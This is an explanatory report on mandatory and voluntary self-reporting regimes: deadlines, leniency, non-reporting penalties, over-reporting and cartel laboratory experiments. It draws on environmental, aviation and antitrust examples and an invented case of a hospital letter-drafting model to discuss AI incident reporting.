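# Mandatory and Voluntary Self-Reporting: How Deadlines and Penalties Work, and What They Imply for AI Failures

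## What self-reporting regimes are and how they differ

Self-reporting means telling an authority about one's own violation, defect or incident before the authority has established it. A self-reporting regime is the set of rules that determine who reports, when reports are due, and how the authority treats those who report and those who stay silent. Governments run such regimes in competition law, environmental protection, export control, aviation, medicine, vehicle safety and data protection. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the economics of enforcement, gives the examples of firms that report breaches of environmental and safety rules, drivers who tell the police about a collision, and, occasionally, criminals who turn themselves in. The European Union and California have more recently enacted reporting duties for AI developers. How well such duties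 can work when a developer discovers a failure months late, or cannot yet explain it, depends on details that governments have tried in many combinations in the older regimes.

A voluntary disclosure is a self-report that no law requires, usually made in return for a lower penalty. Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to report, and failing to do so is itself an offence. Leniency is the reduced penalty or full immunity that an authority gives to those who report. In antitrust, leniency also means the programme that grants it to members of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers.

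### One failure under three schemes

In an invented case, a company sells hospitals a language model that drafts discharge letters. On 2 March it installs an update without running all the tests its licence requires. From then on, the model omits the warning about drug interactions from a small share of letters. In May a support engineer sees one such letter, mistakes the omission for a formatting error and closes the ticket. On 2 July a colleague searching the logs for something else finds several hundred more. The company now knows that it broke a licence condition and that the fault lasted four months. It does not know why the update had this effect or whether any patients were harmed.

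Under a purely voluntary scheme, a company can choose whether to report a failure and faces no penalty if it doesn't. A report takes staff time and could alarm customers or help someone who later sues. The benefit goes mostly to others, such as rival suppliers whose models may have the same flaw. Many companies would therefore repair the model without reporting the failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes a confidential scheme for reporting close calls on US railways in which only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part.

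A leniency scheme gives the company a reason to come forward. Suppose the regulator applied the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which lets a firm that discloses its own violation escape much of the fine. The policy's reporting clock, the time allowed between a stated starting point and the report, is 21 days. Under its discovery rule, the clock starts when the organisation learns of the event, or should have learned of it, rather than when the event happened. Counting from 2 July, the company would have until 23 July to disclose and, in most cases, until 31 August to correct the fault. If a company meets all nine of the policy's conditions, EPA waives the entire part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the violation. Because the letters turned up in a chance search rather than a systematic audit, this company would get a 75% cut in that part instead. EPA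 may still collect whatever money the company saved by skipping the tests.

The engineer's ticket from May may mean that the company discovered the violation earlier. EPA counts a violation as discovered once any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that it has or may have occurred. If the letter in May gave the engineer such a basis, the 21 days ran out in June and the company has already lost its discount. It also loses the discount if the missing warnings caused serious actual harm, which it may not find out until long after 23 July. The company therefore has to decide whether to disclose the violation before it knows whether it will get the discount.

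Now suppose a law obliges the company to report within 15 days of discovery. The report is due on 17 July, whether or not the managers expect to gain from it. If the 15 days ran from the event instead, the deadline would have been 17 March, before anyone at the company had noticed anything. The duty is backed by a non-reporting penalty, a sanction for silence or lateness that is separate from any sanction for the underlying event. Under hit-and-run law, for example, a driver who causes a collision faces a much heavier penalty if they flee than if they stay. Legislators can also choose an escalating penalty, which rises with each day of delay, each repeat offence or each missed offer to come forward.

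On 17 July the engineers still cannot explain the fault. Under a staged reporting duty, the company sends a short first notice by the deadline and fuller reports as it establishes the facts. Wei and Heim think such a duty may suit severe AI incidents, since officials can use the first notice to decide whether to respond while the company keeps investigating. But the duty can also lead to over-reporting, where companies file trivial or uncertain reports to avoid a penalty. The company may start filing a notice for every odd letter, which makes important reports harder to find.

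### The choices that make up a regime

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designer of a reporting system for AI has to specify: the events, the information and the process, the reporters, the timeline, the sharing of information, and the penalties and protections. A study of deadlines and penalties needs to split some of these, which gives eight choices, because when the clock starts matters as much as how long it runs, and a fine for the event has a different effect from a fine for failing to report it. Several of the examples below come from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which US pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff send accounts of safety problems. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

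| Choice | Main options | An existing setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | An individual, an organisation, users or other outsiders | Individual aviation staff in ASRS; the regulated firm under the EPA policy |
| Trigger (the event or finding that makes a report due) | A risky act, a near miss, or actual harm | A violation that "has, or may have, occurred" (EPA) |
| Start of the clock | The event, or its discovery | Discovery by any employee or agent (EPA) |
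| Length of the clock | Hours to months | 72 hours in a US cyber-incident law of 2022; 21 days at EPA |
| Penalty for the event | Full, reduced or none | No gravity-based fine, or a quarter of it (EPA) |
| Penalty for silence | None, fixed or escalating | None in ASRS |
| Protection for reporters | Anonymity, limits on use in enforcement, limits on liability | A bar on most enforcement use of ASRS reports |
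| Who sees the report | The regulator, a separate body, or the public | NASA receives ASRS reports and removes names |

What triggers a report determines what the authority can learn. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, with a 10% chance of a rupture that would do $10 million of harm. The state can penalise the firm $1 million, the expected harm, for using the tank, or wait and penalise it $10 million if there is a spill. Similarly, a reporting rule can require the firm to report the substandard tank or only a spill. Rules triggered only by harm can miss most incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. But Gailmard and colleagues warn that overly broad criteria overwhelm agencies with low-priority reports, and they would begin with a narrow set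 of severe events. Vague criteria let firms dispute what they have to report. When US rules were unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems were safety-related, and one of them later recalled vehicles for the same issues the regulator had identified.

How a regime protects reporters and who receives their reports are linked, because reporters care about who can use a report against them. A regime can serve learning, so that others avoid the same failure, or accountability, so that someone answers for it. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, because the goals usually call for opposite designs. ASRS avoids this conflict by dividing the work between two agencies. NASA, which has no power over pilots, receives the reports, while the FAA keeps its enforcement powers but may not use the reports in enforcement. NASA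 (2021) describes ASRS as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive.

"Voluntary" and "mandatory" are poor labels for sorting regimes into two groups. ASRS is voluntary but still has a deadline, which a National Academies comparison of aviation schemes puts at ten days. Meeting that deadline is a condition of its safe harbour, a rule that protects a reporter who meets stated conditions from some or all penalties. According to *NASA Forms*, from the trade publication AVweb, a pilot who inadvertently breaks a flight rule and reports it within ten days is protected from civil penalties. A pilot who reports late pays no fine for lateness but loses that protection, which may hurt just as much.

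Mandatory reporting can come with lenient treatment of those who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, points to the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 on aviation occurrences. The regulation combines mandatory and voluntary schemes with the removal of identifying details and with "just culture", the principle that staff should not suffer for honest mistakes. Many regimes require reports from some groups and accept voluntary reports from others. Gailmard and colleagues tabulate 11 systems, all but one run by or with US authorities. Four mix mandatory and voluntary reporting, four are entirely voluntary and three are entirely mandatory. For example, drug manufacturers must report adverse reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration, while reports from doctors and patients are voluntary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*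 (2025) suggested a similar split for AI, with mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users.

Someone who owes a large fine loses the same amount by forfeiting a $1 million discount for reporting as by paying a $1 million penalty for not reporting. But a discount is worth nothing to someone who owes no fine for the event itself, while the penalty for not reporting still applies in full. How much this difference matters depends on the kind of event.

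### Deliberate, careless and accidental events

Cartel members know about their violation from the day they agree to it, so a discovery rule would start the clock at once and serve no purpose. Antitrust leniency relies instead on each member's fear that an accomplice will go to the authority first, and it reserves the best terms for the first to come forward. Because order matters, an applicant can get a marker, which holds its place in the queue for leniency while it gathers evidence.

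Many export breaches, by contrast, come from carelessness. For example, a clerk misclassifies a component, the goods leave without a licence, and the exporter finds out at an audit two years later. Usually no accomplice might report the breach first, and the authority may have little chance of finding the shipment by itself. The exporter's decision to report depends on how much reporting would reduce the penalty, how likely the authority is to detect the breach, and how much it adds to the penalty if the exporter stays silent.

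Accidents and unintended defects may not involve a violation. The organisation fears lawsuits, a recall or lost customers more than a fine, and leniency does not protect it from those. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if litigants could not obtain the reports. The organisation may also fail to recognise the problem in front of it, like the engineer with the letter in May, which is a difficulty cartels never have.

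For these reasons, a result from one setting may not hold in another. A race to report first can break up a cartel, but a lone developer with a software fault has nobody to race against. A penalty for silence affects someone who knows about a problem, but it does little about someone who doesn't, except discourage them from looking if the discovery rule counts only actual knowledge. Existing schemes already exclude some kinds of events. FAA's *Business Rules* for ASRS exclude accidents and criminal offences, which go to the accident investigators or to the Department of Justice. EPA excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. It also excludes repeat violations, meaning the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within three years, or a pattern across an owner's facilities within five. The good record of such schemes therefore comes from milder, mostly first-time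 events, and is weak evidence of what a firm would do after a disaster.

A case can also move from one kind to another. The missing warnings in the hospital letters were an accident, and the skipped tests were careless. If the managers decide on 3 July to delete the logs, they add a deliberate violation. That decision is the one a deadline with a penalty for not reporting can most plausibly influence.

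### Reading report counts

Most regimes publish how many reports they receive, and officials like to cite a rise as a success. The count is hard to interpret because it is a product of several things:

reports = events × share of events that someone notices × share of noticed events that someone reports

Suppose an industry has 1,000 events in a year, notices half of them and reports a fifth of those, so the authority receives 100 reports. The next year, a penalty for not reporting takes effect and the authority receives 200. Any one of three changes could explain the increase on its own: the number of events doubled, new monitoring caught every event instead of half, or firms reported two fifths of what they noticed instead of one fifth. Safety may even have improved, since 800 events, with half noticed and half of those reported, would also produce 200 reports. Over-reporting can also raise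 the total by adding reports with no real event behind them.

None of these factors is easy to observe. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) splits the number of events further, into the scale of use and the frequency of harm per unit of use, because a product that doubles its users may double its incidents without becoming more dangerous. How incidents are noticed also varies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors raised 38.3% of production incidents.

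Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, so the several hundred letters could be counted either way. The choice can change a total by orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database, built largely from news stories, for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the number of cases rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries each summarised a very large number of conversations.

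Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends instead of totals, because a stable reporting bias affects both periods being compared alike. This is sensible for many purposes, but it fails when a new deadline or penalty takes effect. Such a rule is meant to change people's willingness to report, so the bias is no longer stable.

Better measures exist, though each needs data from outside the reports. Measuring the share of events reported requires an independent count of events. The FAA concedes that ASRS reports represent only a portion of the total, because some staff do not know of the system, motivation differs between parts of the aviation community, and people judge severity differently. Delay has two parts, from event to discovery and from discovery to report. In the invented case, discovery took four months and reporting took a few days at best, and a reporting deadline directly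 affects only the second part. Checking a report against other evidence shows its quality. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. The measures closest to a regime's purpose are whether the failure was repaired and whether it later recurred.

Researchers can occasionally measure harm without relying on firms' reports. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023) of US state laws that required firms to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and firms there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Because consumers file these complaints, the figures don't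 directly depend on firms' willingness to report, but they do depend on consumers' willingness to complain.

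## Economic theory: when a firm gains by reporting

Economists treat a firm's decision to report as a choice between paying a reduced sanction for certain and risking the full sanction if the authority finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, and later economists extended the model to cover repair, concealment and differences between offenders.

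### The reporting inequality

Call the reduced sanction r, the chance of detection p and the full sanction F. A firm that cares only about its average cost reports when

r ≤ pF

If a firm has a 20% chance of being detected and the full sanction is $10 million, staying silent costs it $2 million on average. The firm therefore reports if the penalty after reporting is $2 million or less.

A non-reporting penalty, N, raises this limit. If the authority catches a firm that did not report, the firm pays F + N, so it reports when r ≤ p(F + N). With N at $5 million, the limit is 20% of $15 million, or $3 million. Kaplow and Shavell cite CERCLA, the US statute on hazardous releases, under which a firm that fails to report a release risks fines or imprisonment separate from any penalty for the release itself.

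With the extra $1 million, the authority can either charge reporters up to $3 million, which makes firms more careful to avoid the event, or keep r at $2 million and inspect less. In the second case, a detection chance of about 13% is enough to make silence as expensive as reporting. For an accident that broke no rule, F is zero, but the risk of N still makes it worth paying up to $1 million to report.

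The penalty N has no effect without some chance of detection, and a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Kaplow and Shavell suggest treating the offender's wealth as the maximum sanction. If the chance of detection is 20%, a start-up with $4 million in assets risks an average of $0.8 million by staying silent, whether the statutory penalty is $10 million or $15 million.

The model also leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which would cost the firm some amount L once the event became known. A firm that reports bears L for certain, while a silent firm bears L only if the authority catches it, so the limit on r falls by (1 − p)L. If L is $2 million, the limit drops from $3 million to $1.4 million. If L is $4 million, the limit drops below zero, and the firm stays silent even if the authority waives the whole sanction.

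### What the authority and the firm save

Kaplow and Shavell's main result is that an authority can add self-reporting to any enforcement scheme, keep deterrence the same and spend less. It does this by setting the penalty for firms that report, r, equal to the expected fine for firms that don't, pF. A firm tempted to break the rule then faces an average cost of $2 million with or without the reporting option, so the same firms break it. The authority spends less because inspectors no longer have to look for the firms that report.

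Suppose 100 firms out of 1,000 break a rule, and an inspection costs $50,000. Without self-reporting, an authority that inspects a fifth of all firms spends $10 million. If the 100 violators report themselves, the authority inspects a fifth of the other 900 and spends $9 million. The saving is proportional to the share of firms that break the rule, so it is small where violations are rare.

Even this saving may not appear in practice. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000), an agency must keep inspectors ready even when it isn't using them, or firms won't believe its threat. Some enforcement also costs the same however many people confess. Friehe's *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (2006) cites Kaplow and Shavell's example of roadside police, where reducing their numbers would weaken deterrence. Reports also take staff time. Malik's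 independent analysis, *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), weighs fewer audits against more frequent penalties, since every firm that reports a violation pays.

Reporting reduces the firm's risk. A one-in-five chance of losing $10 million may threaten its survival, while a certain payment of $2 million does not. A firm that dislikes risk would therefore pay somewhat more than $2 million to avoid the uncertainty.

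When a failure keeps doing damage, early repair may matter more than any of these savings. In *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, Innes (1999) found that firms that report always clean up when it is worth doing, while firms that stay silent clean up only when the authority catches them. He also found that the government can set stiffer penalties for non-reporters at no cost, and so deter the same violations with less enforcement effort.

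Silent firms may also spend money on hiding. Suppose a firm can halve its chance of detection, from 20% to 10%, by spending $0.3 million on scrubbing records. With F + N at $15 million, silence now costs $0.3 million plus an expected $1.5 million. The limit on r falls from $3 million to $1.8 million, so an offer of $2 million no longer brings a report. A larger N makes hiding more attractive because it saves the firm more. Firms that report have no reason to hide anything. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, counts what they save on concealment as a further benefit of self-reporting, and finds that it sometimes lets the government deter offences with less effort.

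### Which firms come forward

In the simplest model, either every violator reports or none does, but real offenders differ in how likely they are to be caught. Friehe's example is an offender who knows that someone witnessed the offence and so faces a high chance of conviction. With F at $10 million and r at $1 million, firms with at least a 10% chance of detection report and the others don't.

The authority could lower r until even the best-hidden firms came forward, but every other violator would then face the same low penalty. Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, finds that the best regime does not get every violator to report. An authority therefore mostly hears from firms it had a good chance of catching anyway, and the failures they report may differ from those that go unreported.

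Firms can also report less than they did. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, had already modelled a firm that faces both a pollution standard and a reporting duty, neither of them perfectly enforced. Kaplow and Shavell deal with understatement by letting offenders choose which of several acts to report. The authority should then inspect those who report a minor act with probability

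(r<sub>max</sub> − r) / (S − r)

where r is the sanction for the act reported, r<sub>max</sub> is the sanction for reporting the worst act, and S is the largest total sanction it can impose. If r<sub>max</sub> is $2 million and S is $10 million, it inspects 20% of those who report nothing and 11% of those who report an act carrying $1 million. It leaves alone those who report the worst. A report of a small violation therefore lowers the chance of an inspection without removing it. Otherwise firms would confess to small things to protect large ones.

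### When a late charge makes silence cheaper

Many legislators want the cost of reporting to rise with delay. Suppose a firm pays $1 million if it reports on time, plus $0.1 million for each day it reports past the deadline, and only firms that report owe the daily charge. With p still at 20%, F at $10 million and N at $5 million, staying silent costs $3 million on average, however long the firm waits. The cost of reporting reaches $3 million 20 days after the deadline, and from then on the firm does better by staying silent.

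One correction is to make silent firms owe the same charge if the authority catches them. A firm deciding on day t then compares 1 + 0.1t with 0.2 × (15 + 0.1t), in millions of dollars. Reporting remains cheaper until day 25. That is only five days longer than without the correction, because a firm that reports is certain to pay the charge, while a silent firm has a one-in-five chance of paying it.

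| Days late | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence, charge on reporters only | Cost of silence, same charge if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| 10 | $2.0m | $3.0m | $3.2m |
| 20 | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.4m |
| 25 | $3.5m | $3.0m | $3.5m |
| 30 | $4.0m | $3.0m | $3.6m |

An escalating penalty gives firms that learn of a failure early, and intend to report it, a reason to report immediately, because each day of delay costs them $0.1 million. It doesn't work on firms that discover the failure late, or whose new managers learn that their predecessors knew about it for a month without reporting it.

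The result depends on when the late charge stops growing and whether the firm can pay it. The last column assumes that a silent firm's charge stops growing on the day the firm decides whether to report. If the charge instead grew until the firm was caught a year after the deadline, the firm would owe $36.5 million in late charges. Silence would then cost $10.3 million on average, and reporting would stay cheaper until day 93. But a firm worth $15 million cannot lose more than that, which brings the turning point back to day 20.

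Capping the charge is a simpler solution. If the charge applies only to firms that report and stops at $1.5 million, reporting never costs more than $2.5 million, less than the $3 million cost of silence. Any cap below $2 million keeps reporting cheaper, however late the firm is. If firms that are caught also owe the capped charge, any cap below $2.5 million has the same effect.

A discovery rule helps firms that could not have reported sooner. The company with the faulty hospital letters found the fault 122 days after the update that caused it. If the daily charge had run from the update, the company would already owe $12.2 million in late charges when it found the fault, so it would keep quiet. Under a discovery rule, it would owe $1 million if it reported. The rule doesn't help a firm that knew all along, unless the firm can convincingly lie about when it found out.

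Detection risk also changes over time. If a customer complaint on day 30 raises p to 50%, silence costs $7.5 million and reporting costs $4 million, so a firm that had decided to keep quiet now reports. If p falls to 10% because old logs expire, silence costs $1.5 million, and reporting stops being worthwhile after day 5.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm knows about its failure, but in many industries it has to search first. Pfaff and Sanchirico cite an estimate by Occidental Petroleum that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four Texas plants, which would produce four to seven million pieces of data.

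Suppose there is a 10% chance that a failure exists, a search costs $0.2 million, and the firm would pay $1 million if it reported a failure. Searching then costs $0.2 million plus 10% of $1 million, or $0.3 million on average. If the firm does not search, the authority has a 5% chance of detecting a failure and would impose a $10 million sanction, so the average cost is 10% × 5% × $10 million, or $0.05 million. The firm therefore saves $0.25 million on average by not searching. Even if the search were free, the firm would still prefer not to search, because the average payment for reporting, $0.1 million, is more than $0.05 million.

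The opposite choice may be better for society. If the failure would do $5 million of harm and costs almost nothing to repair, the $0.2 million search prevents an average of $0.5 million of harm.

Searching for its own violations can cost a firm money. When the brewer Coors reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, it found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's disclosure, without which it would never have known of the violations.

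Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) studied a similar problem in companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. Monitoring staff can prevent crimes, but it can also produce evidence of the crimes it fails to prevent. A company that faces heavy liability may therefore monitor less. Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) extended the analysis to environmental harm, duties to monitor and self-reporting.

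Pfaff and Sanchirico show why no single fine can solve this. Suppose the authority detects 30% of unrepaired harms at firms that have searched for them and 15% at firms that have not, because searches leave documents and informed employees behind. To make a firm that has searched repair everything worth repairing, its average fine across detected and undetected harms should equal the harm, so the fine for a detected harm must be three and a third times the harm. At a firm that has not searched, the same fine averages only half the harm, which gives the firm too little reason to search. The firm is also discouraged from searching because it may find harms that cost more to repair than the damage they do, and the search doubles its average fine for leaving them unrepaired. A negligence rule, which fines only harms worth repairing, removes this second problem but leaves the first.

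#### Rewarding the search or punishing its absence

In principle, the authority could charge firms that did not search double the fine it charges firms that did. Both kinds of firm would then expect to pay for the harm they cause. Arlen's solution also tied the fine to the firm's monitoring effort. But an authority can rarely see how hard a firm looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three things it can see instead.

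One is how the authority found the harm. In their example, 70% of the searching firms that the authority catches give themselves away through revealing documents, compared with 20% of the others. The authority can charge less when it finds such a document and more when it does not. The fines that make both kinds of firm pay for the harm on average are one and a third times the harm with a document and eight times without. (The article's text gives the lower fine as one third of the harm, but its sums work only with one and a third.)

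Another option is to base the fine on whether the firm discloses the harm. With the same detection rates as before, the authority would fine a disclosed harm at its actual cost and an undisclosed one at six and two-thirds times that cost. A firm that has searched and found something expects to pay twice the harm if it stays silent, so it reports and pays only the actual cost. A firm that has not searched has nothing to report and expects to pay the full harm, so it no longer gains by avoiding the search. But this assumes that firms tell the truth. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a firm might disclose minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones, or invent a moderate violation without having searched.

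The last is what the firm would have fixed. Under "inverse negligence", the authority adds a fine when it finds a harm that the firm would have fixed had the firm known about it. A firm that searched has already fixed such harms, so only a firm that didn't look pays extra. However, the authority must know what repairs cost, and the rule punishes firms for not knowing about a harm, which is the reverse of how criminal law usually treats knowledge.

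EPA's full waiver for violations found in a systematic audit is a credit for looking, but a credit may be too small to cover the cost of a search. In the example above, the search costs $0.2 million, but waiving the $1 million sanction saves a firm only $0.1 million on average, because there is a 90% chance that it finds nothing to report. To make the search worthwhile through penalties alone, the authority would have to raise the sanction on firms that had not looked from $10 million to $60 million, or raise its detection rate from 5% to 30%. Pfaff and Sanchirico also cite an objection to generous credits from Dana (1996), that immunity for audited violations weakens the incentive to prevent them.

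A duty to search can work better because the authority can enforce it before anything goes wrong. If the authority checks one firm in five and fines those without a proper search $2 million, skipping the search costs a firm $0.4 million on average, more than the $0.25 million it saves. The authority then has to judge whether a search was proper. The authority could also apply the non-reporting penalty, N, to failures that a firm should have known about. On its own, this adds little in the example. With N at $5 million, the cost of not searching rises only from $0.05 million to $0.075 million.

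### Evidence and the authority's own searches

Inspectors sometimes clear guilty firms and condemn innocent ones, and Kaplow and Shavell allow for both errors. If inspectors clear a quarter of the guilty firms they inspect, a guilty firm that stays silent expects to pay 20% × 75% × $10 million, or $1.5 million, and the limit on r falls too. A lower standard of evidence would condemn more guilty firms but also more innocent ones. If inspectors wrongly condemn 5% of the innocent firms they inspect, an innocent firm that stays silent expects to lose $0.1 million. In Friehe's model, the reduced sanction must therefore be at least this much, or innocent firms would gain by confessing to things they had not done.

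The model also requires the authority to keep inspecting firms that don't report, even though these inspections find only innocent firms if every guilty firm reports. An agency short of money will be tempted to stop them. If firms come to expect a detection rate of 5%, the expected cost of silence falls to 5% of $15 million, or $0.75 million, and an r of $1 million no longer leads them to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that an agency that drops its threat of random audits saves money now but probably weakens its incentives later. Gerlach's *Self-Reporting, Investigation, and Evidentiary Standards* (2013) studies the reporting decision together with the authority's investigations and the proof it requires. It makes sense to study them together because p and the chance of conviction depend partly on how many firms come forward.

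### The race among accomplices

A cartel member has to consider what its accomplices will do as well as what the authority might find. Suppose two firms are in a cartel. If both stay silent, each expects $3 million in further profits and faces a 20% chance of a $10 million fine. If either reports, the profits end, the first to report pays nothing, and the other pays the full fine. If both rush to report, each has an even chance of being first.

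Each firm is better off if both stay silent, since $3 million in profits outweighs an average fine of $2 million. But if only one firm reports, the other loses $10 million, when racing to report would have reduced its average loss to $5 million. Each firm therefore does better by reporting if it believes there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will. The authority can break up the cartel by making its members distrust each other, even if its own chance of finding them stays the same. If that chance, p, rises from 20% to 35%, silence is no longer profitable even for a firm that fully trusts its partner.

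A discount for the second firm to report weakens the incentive to report first. With a 50% discount, the second firm pays $5 million instead of $10 million. A firm will then report only if it sees at least about a 29% chance that its partner will report.

Harrington's *Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (2008) separates this "race to the courthouse" from two other effects. A firm that plans to cheat on the cartel can also use leniency to avoid a fine, which makes cheating more attractive. But leniency also lowers the fines that cartel members expect to pay, which makes joining a cartel less risky. Motta and Polo, in *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution* (2003), also found that reduced fines can encourage collusion, but they still favoured leniency for authorities with limited resources, including for firms that come forward after an investigation has opened. In *Divide et Impera* (2004),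 Spagnolo proposed rewarding the first firm to report with money from the other members' fines.

When a firm has caused a failure alone, no other participant can report first and claim immunity, so the firm compares r only with p(F + N). An employee or customer who might tell the authority raises p but does not usually compete with the firm for the same immunity.

### When firms report too much

Raising N can also lead to over-reporting. Takáts modelled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), using the reports that banks file on transactions they suspect involve money laundering. The government uses the reports to choose whom to investigate, and fines banks that fail to report real laundering. If the fines are too high, banks report even mildly suspicious transactions and the government can no longer tell which reports matter.

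For example, a hypothetical bank sees 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being criminal, 1,000 with a 2% chance and 10,000 with a 0.2% chance. Each report costs the bank $1,000 to prepare. If it fails to report a criminal transaction, the government finds out 10% of the time and fines the bank. The government can investigate at most 500 reports. If it receives more, it picks which ones to investigate at random because they all look alike.

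| Fine for not reporting | Reports filed | Crimes among them | Crimes the government finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $1 million | 1,100 | 70 | About 32 |
| $10 million | 11,100 | 90 | About 4 |

Under the highest fine, banks' reports include the most crimes, but the government discovers the fewest. Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. With a fine of $10 million, a fee of $20,000 would again leave only the 100 most suspicious transactions worth reporting. But a fee would be a strange choice for a regime that struggles to get any reports at all. Requiring the bank to state on the form how suspicious it is could also help, if it answers honestly, because the government could then investigate the most suspicious transactions first.

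Takáts found that the US record fitted the model. As fines on banks rose, banks filed more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is suggestive, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. Banks also report on their customers, whereas a firm that reports its own failure risks a sanction, lawsuits and lost business. The penalty for not reporting would therefore probably have to be larger to make such a firm file trivial reports.

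## Laboratory and field experiments on self-reporting

The theory is hard to test on real firms because a rise in detected cartels may only mean that more cartels exist. Legislators also change the rules too rarely for clean comparisons, as Hinloopen and Soetevent point out in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs* (2008). Economists have therefore asked students to run imaginary firms in a laboratory, where the experimenter sees every cartel, including those that nobody reports.

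### How the cartel games work

In *Blowing the Whistle* (Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, 2007), groups of three subjects sold the same product, and the one with the lowest price took the whole market. Before setting prices, they could agree to talk, which counted as forming a cartel and put them at risk of a fine of 10% of their revenue. Fewer groups formed cartels when members could reduce the fine by reporting than when they couldn't. But the subjects played only once, so nobody had to play again with partners they had reported. Hinloopen and Soetevent argue that this one-round design probably overstates the benefits of leniency.

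Hinloopen and Soetevent had 52 groups of three Amsterdam undergraduates play at least 20 rounds in the same groups. Subjects chose prices between 101 and 110, and the cheapest seller earned the difference between its price and 100. A cartel had a 15% chance of detection each round. Under leniency, the first member to report paid no fine, the second paid half and the third paid all of it. Each report cost one point. Suppose the members agree on 107 and one of them charges 106, earning 6 points. If another member reports the cartel, the cheat owes a fine of 10.6 points and loses 4.6 overall. If the cheat reports first, it avoids the fine, pays one point for the report and keeps 5.

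In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) put 390 subjects in Stockholm and Rome into pairs. After each round, there was a 15% chance that everyone would get a new partner. Each subject earned 100 points a round by competing and 180 by colluding fully. A subject who undercut the collusive price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. A cartel had a 10% chance of detection each round, and the fine was 200 points per member.

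Members could report at two points in each round, before and after they saw their partner's price. This let Bigoni and colleagues tell apart cheats who reported to escape the fine and victims who reported in revenge.

### Cartel formation and reporting

In Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment, groups formed cartels in 47% of rounds when talking carried no risk, 27% when they risked a fine and 13% when members could also apply for leniency. Individual subjects agreed to talk about as often under leniency as under the fine alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a cartel needed all three members to agree, and about 10% of subjects under leniency refused in every round, which blocked some cartels.

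Bigoni and colleagues found a similar ranking. In their experiment, the competitive price was 3 and the most profitable collusive price was 9. Under leniency, a cartel member who reported alone paid no fine, and if both members reported at the same time, each paid half the fine. Under the reward rule, a member who reported alone also received the partner's fine.

| Result | No ban | Fine alone | Fine with leniency | Fine with reward |
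|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects outside a cartel who tried to form one | 84% | 57% | 38% | 48% |
| Rounds in which a pair was in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported in a given round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Members who undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |
| Average price | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

Right after undercutting their partner, subjects secretly reported the cartel 0.2% of the time under the fine alone, which gave no discount for reporting, compared with 70% under leniency and 90% under the reward rule. This fits the reporting inequality, because reporting without a discount meant paying 200 points for certain to avoid a 10% chance per round of paying the same amount.

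Subjects also reported more often with practice. Under leniency, about 60% of cheats reported secretly in the first five rounds, and more than 90% did so in the last five. A firm that discovers its first serious failure has had no practice, so the early figure may be the better guide to its behavior. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment, only 51% of the cheats who won the market applied for leniency, although the theory predicted that all of them would.

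Under the fine alone, 29% of subjects whose partner had cheated reported the cartel after seeing the prices, even though each lost 200 points by doing so. Bigoni and colleagues ran another version in Rome in which subjects changed partners every round, so they could gain nothing later from punishing a cheat. In that version, 32% of cheated subjects reported, compared with 20% in Rome when subjects could meet the same partner again.

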